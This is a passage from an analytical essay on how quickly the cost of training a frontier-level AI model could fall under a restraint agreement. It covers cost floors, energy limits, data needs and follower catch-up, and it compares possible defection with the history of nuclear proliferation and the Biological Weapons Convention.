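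Only some of the seven gains would lower the cost of a fixed capability. Direct exchange between copies, for example, makes a team of AI systems more capable without making any of them cheaper to train. The clearest saving comes from more data. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but, at one data point a second, receives only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla rule, language models should get about 20 data points per weight. If the rule held for brains, a much smaller model trained on more data could match a brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute than a lifetime takes. That would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost $20 to $200.

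The saving is unlikely to go that far. At six operations per weight for each data point, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights, a fifth the size of GPT-2. Such a small model might reason well, but it would have to look up most facts. For a model with one expert's abilities, a reasonable range for the minimum is 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or $2,000 to $200 million at current prices. The lower end allows for a model that learns a thousand times as efficiently as a person, and the upper end assumes that the brain does as much computing as the top of Carlsmith's main range.

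All these limits come from informal judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that its simulations and growth equations look much more rigorous than the evidence behind them. The criticism is fair, and Davidson and Houlden themselves say that the estimate of the limits involves a lot of guesswork. This weakens any claim about where the cost floor lies, but hardly affects the conclusion that a long restraint period would reach it. If the floor were three orders of magnitude lower, costs falling 3× a year would reach it only about six years later.

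### The least energy that computing needs

Chips have a floor of their own. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the chip keeps no record of which. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, and Forethought assumes 10 to cover the intermediate steps. This puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for current chips. Reversible circuits, whose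 inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, could in principle use even less energy, but they are very hard to build with present technology.

The energy efficiency of conventional chips would stop improving well before Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit to store a bit reliably, and they assumed that each operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ such operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. Adjusted for the simpler arithmetic, that is about 200 times as efficient as an H100. The energy efficiency of graphics processors has recently doubled about every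 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take 21 years.

These limits are on energy use, but a defector has to pay for chips as well as electricity. The 35-year calculation for chips assumes that price-performance can improve by as many orders of magnitude as energy efficiency can. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about ten times as much in 2023 as the electricity it uses in five years, so the total cost would fall only about elevenfold if chips became free but no more energy-efficient.

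The cost of electricity would still not stop many defectors. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the H100s alone would use about 490,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $49,000 at 10 cents each. With chips 200 times as efficient, the electricity would cost about $240, and at Landauer's limit it would cost a tenth of a cent. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, which would cost $530 at the same price. If software ever becomes as efficient as human learning, the energy for a run will be cheap even on 2022 chips like the H100.

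### Data and practice

Training also requires data, and there may be a minimum amount that neither better algorithms nor better chips can reduce. Current language models learn from 100,000 to 1 million times more text than a person processes in a lifetime, according to Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026). Davidson expects AI researchers to find methods that need no more examples than a person does, since human learning shows that this is possible. He also argues that a good learning method usually works in fields it was not designed for, as when AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* is more cautious and suggests that such efficiency will probably require new paradigms.

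Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects that efficient learning does not help when there is no relevant data. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but has few records of the steps people took while doing these things. Programming is an exception because the published code is the work itself. Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing data, because an AI system cannot tell whether it is improving at a task it has never tried in the real world.

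Reed disputes the idea that AI could surpass everyone at everything without leaving a data centre. A defector who only wants to match an existing model has an easier task, because somebody has already collected its training data. If those data are still private, the defector must collect them again. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would give about 300 years of experience in four months. At $5,000 per person per month, this would cost $20 million per occupation, about ten times the computing bill for a human lifetime of learning. A method that learned as efficiently as a person might need only ten years of experience, which 30 people could record in four months for $600,000.

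Reed's objection is strongest for projects that nobody has ever carried out. Nobody has built an interstellar settlement fleet, for example, so there are no experienced builders to record. A defector's AI would have to learn parts of that work from real trials, which cost far more than computing and are harder to hide.

### If AI automates research before restraint begins

The minimum compute needed to train a capable model is the same whenever restraint begins, but how much further the requirement can fall depends on the starting date. A cap on training imposed now could slow the decline to 1.3× a year, in which case the thousandfold fall from 10²⁷ FLOP to the human-lifetime figure would take 26 years.

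If restraint started later, there might be no such delay. Davidson and Houlden model what would happen once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth would. They count each year of ordinary progress as a tenfold gain in effective compute and hold the number of chips fixed, so the gains would have to come entirely from better software. Three years' worth is a factor of 1,000. If the same software cut the compute needed to match an existing model by that factor, which it might not, a model equal to the best of 2026 would need only 10²⁴ FLOP. If restraint began after such a burst, that training run would cost $2 million from the first day, before chip prices fell any further.

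The same burst would also raise the target for anyone trying to match the frontier. Most of the possible software improvements would already have been made, so the compute needed to reach that target would then fall slowly, even if researchers published freely. A late start therefore helps defectors who need only the abilities of an earlier model much more than it helps those who must match the strongest models of their time.

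## When states, firms and small groups could afford a run

If the cost of matching a frontier model eventually settles somewhere between a few thousand dollars and a few hundred million, most governments and many companies will be able to pay for a training run. How soon depends on what such a model costs at the start, how fast that cost falls and how much each possible defector can spend. A rich state could afford a run decades before a small group could, so the number of possible defectors from an agreement would grow over time.

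### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide developers into three groups. Large compute investors spend whatever it takes to lead the field. Secondary actors, such as big companies that add AI to their products, spend heavily without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and hobbyists, have small budgets. In an extended version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a developer gets for i dollars as

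p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. On a graph with dollars along the bottom and performance up the side, the curve therefore shifts both left (the access effect, the same performance for less money) and up (the performance effect, better performance for the same money).

If a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance, the large investors reach that level first, the secondary actors some years later, and the compute-limited actors later still. By then the large investors have moved on to abilities that nobody else has. In practice, the large investors have also raised their spending faster than others and kept some discoveries to themselves, which lengthens their lead.

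Pilz and colleagues rely on that lead to defend against weaker models, but the lead shrinks on tasks where models approach a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else could catch up.

A cap on development works like a legal performance ceiling, stopping the performance effect but not the access effect. The signatories would still have far more chips than most defectors, and Pilz and colleagues think that leaders at a ceiling could keep defending themselves effectively by running more or faster copies of their models. More copies may help little in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model.

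### What a frontier run costs in 2026

The most expensive training run with a published estimate cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Poleg reports this in *The price of the frontier*, using data from Epoch AI up to July 2026. The estimate covers energy and the share of the chips' working life that the run used up.

The true maximum is probably higher. A tenfold rise over that period is about 2× a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5× a year, and developers rarely disclose enough about their newest models to estimate their cost. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s would cost $1 billion to $2.1 billion. A company that owns newer chips would pay less, so $1 billion is a reasonable round figure for the largest final run of 2026.

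The research behind a final run costs several times as much. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Period | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
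| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, AI-generated text and models the companies never released. If final runs still make up about a tenth of the total, a developer whose largest run costs $1 billion spends about $10 billion on computing for research and development. The leading companies' budgets are large enough that they could include that much. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for the year. Both totals include the cost of serving customers.

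DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows that a model's final training run can cost far less than its full development. The final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, as *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which many news reports treated as the price of the model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had taken 11 times as many hours on better chips.

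If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at the three companies, that computing cost $25 million to $58 million in total. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model. Including staff at that share would bring DeepSeek's total to between $35 million and $115 million, or 6 to 20 times the $5.6 million cost of the final run. Someone who already knew exactly what to do could spend only the $5.6 million, but DeepSeek also had to pay for the research that led to that run.

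Anthropic's costs follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The company told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Yet Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Another $2.7 billion went to running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else, about 70 cents for every dollar spent on training compute.

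### The years until a given budget is enough

If a run costs C at the start and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it costs C ÷ gᵗ after t years. It comes within a budget of B when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

For example, a fall from $10 billion to $1 million is a factor of 10,000. If the cost falls 2.5× a year, this takes ln(10,000) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 10 years. The next table starts from $10 billion, which is roughly what a frontier model costs a developer that does all its own research. Each yearly factor in the table combines a rate for methods with a rate for chips, both taken from the ranges given earlier.

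| Yearly fall in cost | Methods × chips | Until $100 million is enough | Until $1 million is enough | Until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2 × 1.1 | 18 years | 35 years | 53 years |
| 2.5× | 1.9 × 1.3 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 4.5× | 3 × 1.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |

Almost any mid-sized state and thousands of companies could find $100 million. A small firm, a rich individual or a well-funded extremist group could raise $1 million, and many people have $10,000 in savings. The bottom row is roughly the slow end of the range that restraint on use would allow. If methods improved by 20× a year instead of 3×, an individual could afford the run after about four years.

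The starting cost matters less than how fast it falls. A defector who could skip most of the research might start from $1 billion instead of $10 billion, which would bring every date forward by nine years if costs fell by a factor of 1.3 a year, but by only a year and a half if they fell by a factor of 4.5. Budgets also grow, and if they grew 2% a year, the longest wait in the table would shrink from 53 years to 49.

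The formula assumes that a defector with enough money can get the chips, which is realistic for now. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. By the sales figures given earlier, the rest amounts to at least 11 million H100s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over a year would need 80,000 H100s, less than 1% of that.

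### Costs that fall more slowly

Computing is only part of the bill. If data and staff cost a constant amount K, the money left for computing is B − K, and the formula becomes

t = ln(C/(B − K)) / ln(g)

If K, the cost of everything except computing, is as large as the budget, the run is unaffordable at any computing price. Twenty engineers at $250,000 each cost $5 million a year. That would be 5% of the budget for a state with $100 million, but a group with $1 million could not pay them.

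K would probably fall too, as AI systems took over more of the engineering. If it halved every ten years and computing costs fell 1.3× a year, a budget of $1 million would be enough after 37 years, only two years later than in the table. If computing costs fell at either of the faster rates, it would take 23 years, instead of 10 or 6, because by then the engineers would cost far more than the chips. A budget of $10,000 would take 90 years at any of the three rates, so small groups could afford the computing long before they could afford the expertise.

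Halving every ten years may be much too slow, though. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. A model that could do the engineers' work, and did not refuse it, might reduce K to a small sum within a few years.

Publishing training methods can cut the cost of a run even faster. With Karpathy's public nanochat code, anyone can rent a machine and match GPT-2 without hiring an engineer. If one defector published a complete recipe for a frontier-equivalent model, including the code and data, later developers would pay for little more than computing.

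The cost floor has the opposite effect. For a model with one expert's abilities, the estimates given earlier put the floor between $2,000 and $200 million at current chip prices, and the estimate based on a human lifetime of learning is $2.1 million. Once methods reach the floor, only cheaper chips can reduce the cost. The next table shows the effect when methods improve 1.9× a year and chips 1.3×, excluding staff and data costs.

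| Cost floor at current chip prices | Until $100 million is enough | Until $1 million is enough | Until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| $2.1 million | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| $200 million | 5 years | 20 years | Never |

With the highest floor, $10,000 is never enough, because electricity alone would cost about $24,000 even on conventional chips at their estimated efficiency limit. A model that had to match a frontier system in every field would have a higher floor than one that had to match a single expert. No plausible floor would keep out states, but a high one would keep out individuals and delay small groups by about a decade at these rates.

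### How quickly others caught up with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's 2026 data include higher-scoring models from at least eight other developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku scored slightly above GPT-4 in October 2024, 19 months after GPT-4 was released. In May 2025 DeepSeek's R1 scored 142 with about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. That fivefold reduction over 26 months is 2.1× a year, but the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster, since R1 is a much better model.

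According to its accounts, Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for all its research before releasing GLM-4.6 in September 2025. The model scores 141, about the same as o3-mini, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI had spent 23 times as much on research computing in 2024. If falling costs explained the whole difference in spending, they would have fallen by a factor of about 110 a year.

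Costs surely did not fall that fast. Much of OpenAI's money went to research that had nothing to do with o3-mini. Followers also benefit from coming later. Denain and Wu note, for instance, that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. A defector would have most of these advantages, so a well-funded company or state might match the old frontier several years sooner than in the table.

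However, the evidence that followers need less computing for experiments is mixed. A company that copies proven ideas should be able to use a larger share of its computing for final runs. MiniMax did use a larger share, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Open-weight models give an ongoing measure of how far followers trail. On the Epoch index, the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train for questions they have never seen. Chinese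 models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI.

These short delays apply to companies that spend $100 million or more a year on research, so they are weak evidence of when someone with $1 million could train a similar model. Epoch AI also lists the finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year, but that finding is about the cost of running a model that someone else has already paid to train.

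### National models

Mid-sized states have not been able to reach the frontier through spending alone. American companies have developed every frontier model on the Epoch index since 2023, and the eight developers that overtook GPT-4 are all American or Chinese. Several other governments have paid for their own models, with more modest results.

In 2023 a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, training Falcon would cost about $5 million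 and training Apertus about $9 million.

DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Apertus, and scored 146 on the Epoch index. Neither national model matched the best models of its time. The Swiss team had aims besides capability, such as supporting more than 1,000 languages and excluding data whose owners had objected. Still, the comparison suggests that these projects were short of good training data, practice examples and people who had trained leading models before. The crossing times are therefore the earliest dates a state could succeed, and a state with little experience might need several attempts.

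### Whether small budgets end up nearly as good

A follower who reaches the old frontier is still behind the leader, as long as the leader keeps advancing. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that this lead over "meek" models, those trained on a small fixed budget, will eventually stop mattering much. If they are right, restraint on use would gradually lose one of its main advantages, which is that everyone else could use stronger models against a defector.

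They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57× as much each year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4× a year) and better methods (2.8× a year). The measure of quality is the loss L, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls with effective compute C as

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove. Halving the rest takes about 90 times as much compute, and halving it again takes another 90 times. The gap between the two developers is

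gap = 1070 × (C_meek^(−0.155) − C_leader^(−0.155))

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap widens at first and then closes. With these numbers it peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is 0.09, even though the leader is then spending 340,000 times as much. After twenty years it is 0.01, and the leader's run would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. No company could sustain that spending, and if the leader's spending slowed, the gap would close sooner.

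Test scores level off in a similar way. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that for the largest models, ten times the compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, and that scores will level off near 95%. Gundlach and colleagues add that the leader stays ahead for longer on tasks with several steps. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, a model that is right 80% of the time succeeds on 33% of attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time succeeds on 59%.

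The data from Gundlach and colleagues only partly support the argument. Among models that cost the user $0.50 to $1 per million fragments of text, the best had almost caught up with the overall leaders on MMLU-Pro, but that result concerns the price of using a model, not training one. When the researchers used a model's size as a rough substitute for its training budget, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

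Restraint on development would also slow the process. At the modeled rates, the developer with the fixed budget halves its removable error every 3.3 years. If costs fell only 1.3× a year, each halving would take 17 years.

### Where a lead can last

Three of the same researchers returned to the question a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), which shows that the answer depends on the measure used. If the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap between the leader and a fixed-budget developer always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap normally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly.

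The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious limit. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and the model fails at each with a small probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about

n ≈ ln 2 / ε

steps. A model that fails at 1% of steps can handle tasks of about 69 steps. One that fails at 0.5% can handle about 139. On a test of single steps, the two models score 99% and 99.5% and look almost the same, but the better one can take on projects twice as long. As errors keep falling, the gap in single-step scores closes while the gap in task length grows.

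In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power can help only against other computers.

For some dangerous abilities, Fogelson and colleagues think the harm comes mostly from crossing a fixed threshold. Their examples include automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. An open-weight model has already reached one such threshold. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned a published security fix for the Firefox browser into a working attack for about $1,000, before the fix reached users. A better closed model did not remove that ability, though defenders might use one to deliver fixes sooner. A leader's advantage could last where the harm depends on speed, the number of targets or outwitting an active opponent.

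Secrecy would also slow convergence. Both papers assume that all developers have the same methods, but leading companies keep many of their methods and much of their data private. Fogelson and colleagues reply that a developer with a fixed budget still catches up eventually on any measure with a limit, provided that shared progress does not stop. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure what happens when models learn by practising tasks or from text written by other models. Their argument is about learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and a model that learns beyond that text may have much more left to gain from extra compute.

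The recent record does not show open models steadily catching up with the leaders. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A lag of the same length is also now a larger gap in scores, because the best score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. But the theory predicts that gaps widen before they close, so a few years of widening cannot refute it. The theory would be in more doubt if the gap kept growing on a test with a fixed maximum long after the leaders had neared that maximum.

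The dispute matters mainly for restraint on use, because under a cap on development a defector can catch up whether or not the measure has a limit, unless the cost floor is too high. If the leaders keep improving, they can stay ahead on a measure without a limit for as long as they keep investing, but this does not stop others from reaching levels the leaders have already passed.

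## From being able to train a model to doing it: the record of other banned technologies

Someone who can afford to train an unrestrained model may still choose not to. The yearly chance that anyone defects depends on how many actors can train such a model and how often those actors go ahead. No long agreement to restrain AI exists yet, so any estimate of how often they go ahead has to come from other technologies. Nuclear weapons have the best-documented record.

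### How many states could build a bomb, and how many did

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of the isotope that splits easily, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Political scientists say that a state with such plants but no weapons has nuclear latency.

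Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) tried to list every such plant that any country started to build between 1939 and 2012. They searched trade journals and other public records for each of the 69 countries that had run a research reactor, and counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. Ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

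The proportion of able countries that built weapons rises if "able" means able to make enough fissile material for a bomb. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, raised the count to 33 countries. Lodgaard notes in a review of the book that 13 of them only reached partial latency, with laboratories that could produce grams of fissile material. The other 20 could make enough for at least one bomb, and half of them built weapons.

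These proportions partly reflect what the states wanted, since many became capable because they were already interested in a bomb. Of Fuhrmann and Tkach's 31 countries, 22 built plants at least partly for military purposes, and 21 built at least one in secret. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* counts countries by intention instead, and also finds 31 that at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and more than half of those, ten states, acquired weapons.

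A defection rate also depends on how many years each state had the option. The number of countries with working plants changed little after the early 1970s and peaked at 22 in 1987. If about 20 countries had plants in a typical year and eight of those already had weapons, then about 12 unarmed states could have gone further each year, or roughly 500 state-years between 1970 and 2012. Four states (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired weapons in that time, a rate of about 0.8% of capable states a year. The next table repeats the calculation for a narrower and a wider definition of "capable". The top row assumes that half of the 12 could make a whole bomb.

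| Who counts as capable | Unarmed states in a typical year | Chance per state per year |
|---|---|---|
| States able to make material for a bomb | 6 | 1.6% |
| States with any enrichment or reprocessing plant | 12 | 0.8% |
| All states | 150 | 0.06% |

In every row, the world gains a new nuclear state about once every 11 years. With only four events, the middle figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2%.

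### What separates the states that went ahead

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Using data from 1945 to 2000, they fitted hazard models, which estimate a state's chance of moving to a given stage in a given year and how that chance varies with the state's circumstances. Nine states acquired weapons in those 56 years, and about 130 states existed on average, which implies a rate of a little over 0.1% per state per year. States with a lasting military rival and frequent disputes were more likely to seek weapons, and states allied with a great power were less likely to.

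Jo and Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) used one statistical model for having a weapons programme and another for possessing weapons. Technical capability and security threats helped predict which states had programmes. Threats, economic strength and domestic politics predicted which states had weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five states from having nuclear weapons, were less likely to start a programme, though states that didn't want a bomb also had the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

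Both studies had trouble measuring capability. Jo and Gartzke combined seven indicators of a state's resources into a single scale. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score on this scale in 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. Mismeasurement of this kind could make technology look less important than it was.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that technical difficulty no longer keeps most states from enriching uranium for weapons. In the 1940s, an American enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of the gas centrifuges that replaced this technology, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two isotopes by weight. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build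 a centrifuge plant. A plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, it might have cost as little as $20 million.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, and access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines had not changed, but ordinary industrial skill had improved enough to build them. Because a small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, Kemp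 wants governments to put less effort into controlling technology and more into addressing states' reasons for wanting weapons.

New nuclear states became rarer as the technology became easier. If cost had been the main obstacle, they would have become more common. Wellerstein's *Nuclear proliferation* lists the first tests: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel acquired weapons in the 1960s without announcing it, and South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and later dismantled it. The first five states took 20 years to acquire weapons, and the next five took 42. Fuhrmann counted nine armed states at the end of 2024, the same number as in 2006.

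A restraint agreement would need to give states reasons not to defect that are as strong as the reasons they had not to build nuclear weapons. American allies had less need of a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. Fuhrmann thinks some states also gained by stopping before they built one, since rivals treated them more carefully once they could. Rival states' votes at the United Nations became 8% to 12% more similar after one of the pair acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology and did not race for a bomb, but 10% to 32% less similar if it did race. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) adds that a civil nuclear programme makes a hidden military one easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Force also played a part, as when Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

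The treaty did not do all this alone. According to an article excerpted by Bunk, a website about American history, the early NPT had no effective verification, ran for only 25 years, and lacked France, China and several states with active weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so their weapons did not violate it. North Korea is the only member to have acquired a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Cheating short of building a bomb has been more common. Between 1991 and 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check members' nuclear material, found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of their inspection agreements.

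Motives can also change quickly. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering building their own uranium enrichment plants because Russia, which has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, has become an unreliable supplier. These countries want fuel for power stations, but the plants would also bring them closer to a bomb.

### Whether the knowledge could fade

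If people forget how to make a banned technology, fewer actors can make it, even without enforcement. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* that this could happen to nuclear weapons. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and pass on in person. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. If two generations passed without anyone designing a bomb, the tacit knowledge might vanish, and a state that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it.

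The first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the work involved. The original plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental physicists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, most of them solving practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but considered a prediction good if it came within 25% of the measured yield. They relied on judgement where the programs fell short. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful, and one designer who tried to write a secret textbook of the craft gave up. The United States never had more than about eighty good designers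 at once.

Other countries were also slow to copy the bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, though much of that delay came from producing the plutonium. Iraq bought a lot of modern equipment from the mid-1970s, but it was short of skilled people and had no finished design by 1991. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) accordingly treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

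MacKenzie sets out several of the case's limits. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not. Work on nuclear power and conventional explosives preserves related skills. Some of the designers were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, so they had an interest in saying that computer programs could not replace experience.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that designing a basic atomic bomb takes less hidden skill than the interviews imply. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of the subject and gave them only unclassified sources. In under three years they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible, though they never had to build it.

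AI training depends much less on this kind of knowledge. MacKenzie himself says that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one, and a training method is a program. Karpathy's nanochat code for matching GPT-2 will still work in forty years if someone can find or emulate a machine that runs it. But published code leaves out some of the craft, such as knowing which data to use, which small-scale tricks fail in large models, and how to rescue a run that is going wrong. A shortage of this craft may be part of why the Swiss and Emirati national models fell short.

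However, a newcomer could learn to train models faster than to design nuclear weapons. A weapons designer had to wait for a nuclear test to find out whether an idea worked, whereas someone training a small model can find out in a few hours for less than $100. An old open-weight model can also explain training code and find mistakes in it, so copies of the model preserve some of the skill that would otherwise be lost when the people who have it die.

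Chipmaking is closer to the nuclear case, as the Shenzhen EUV project's reliance on former ASML employees showed. A restraint agreement might therefore be able to rely on the loss of expertise to keep advanced chips scarce, but not to keep training methods unavailable.

### Three breaches and how they came to light

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that looked after the treaty's official documents, expanded its programme at about the time the ban took effect in 1975. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories.

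In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused them of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, which had taken effect in 1975, but Western scientists disagreed about the evidence for more than a decade. The doubts ended only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

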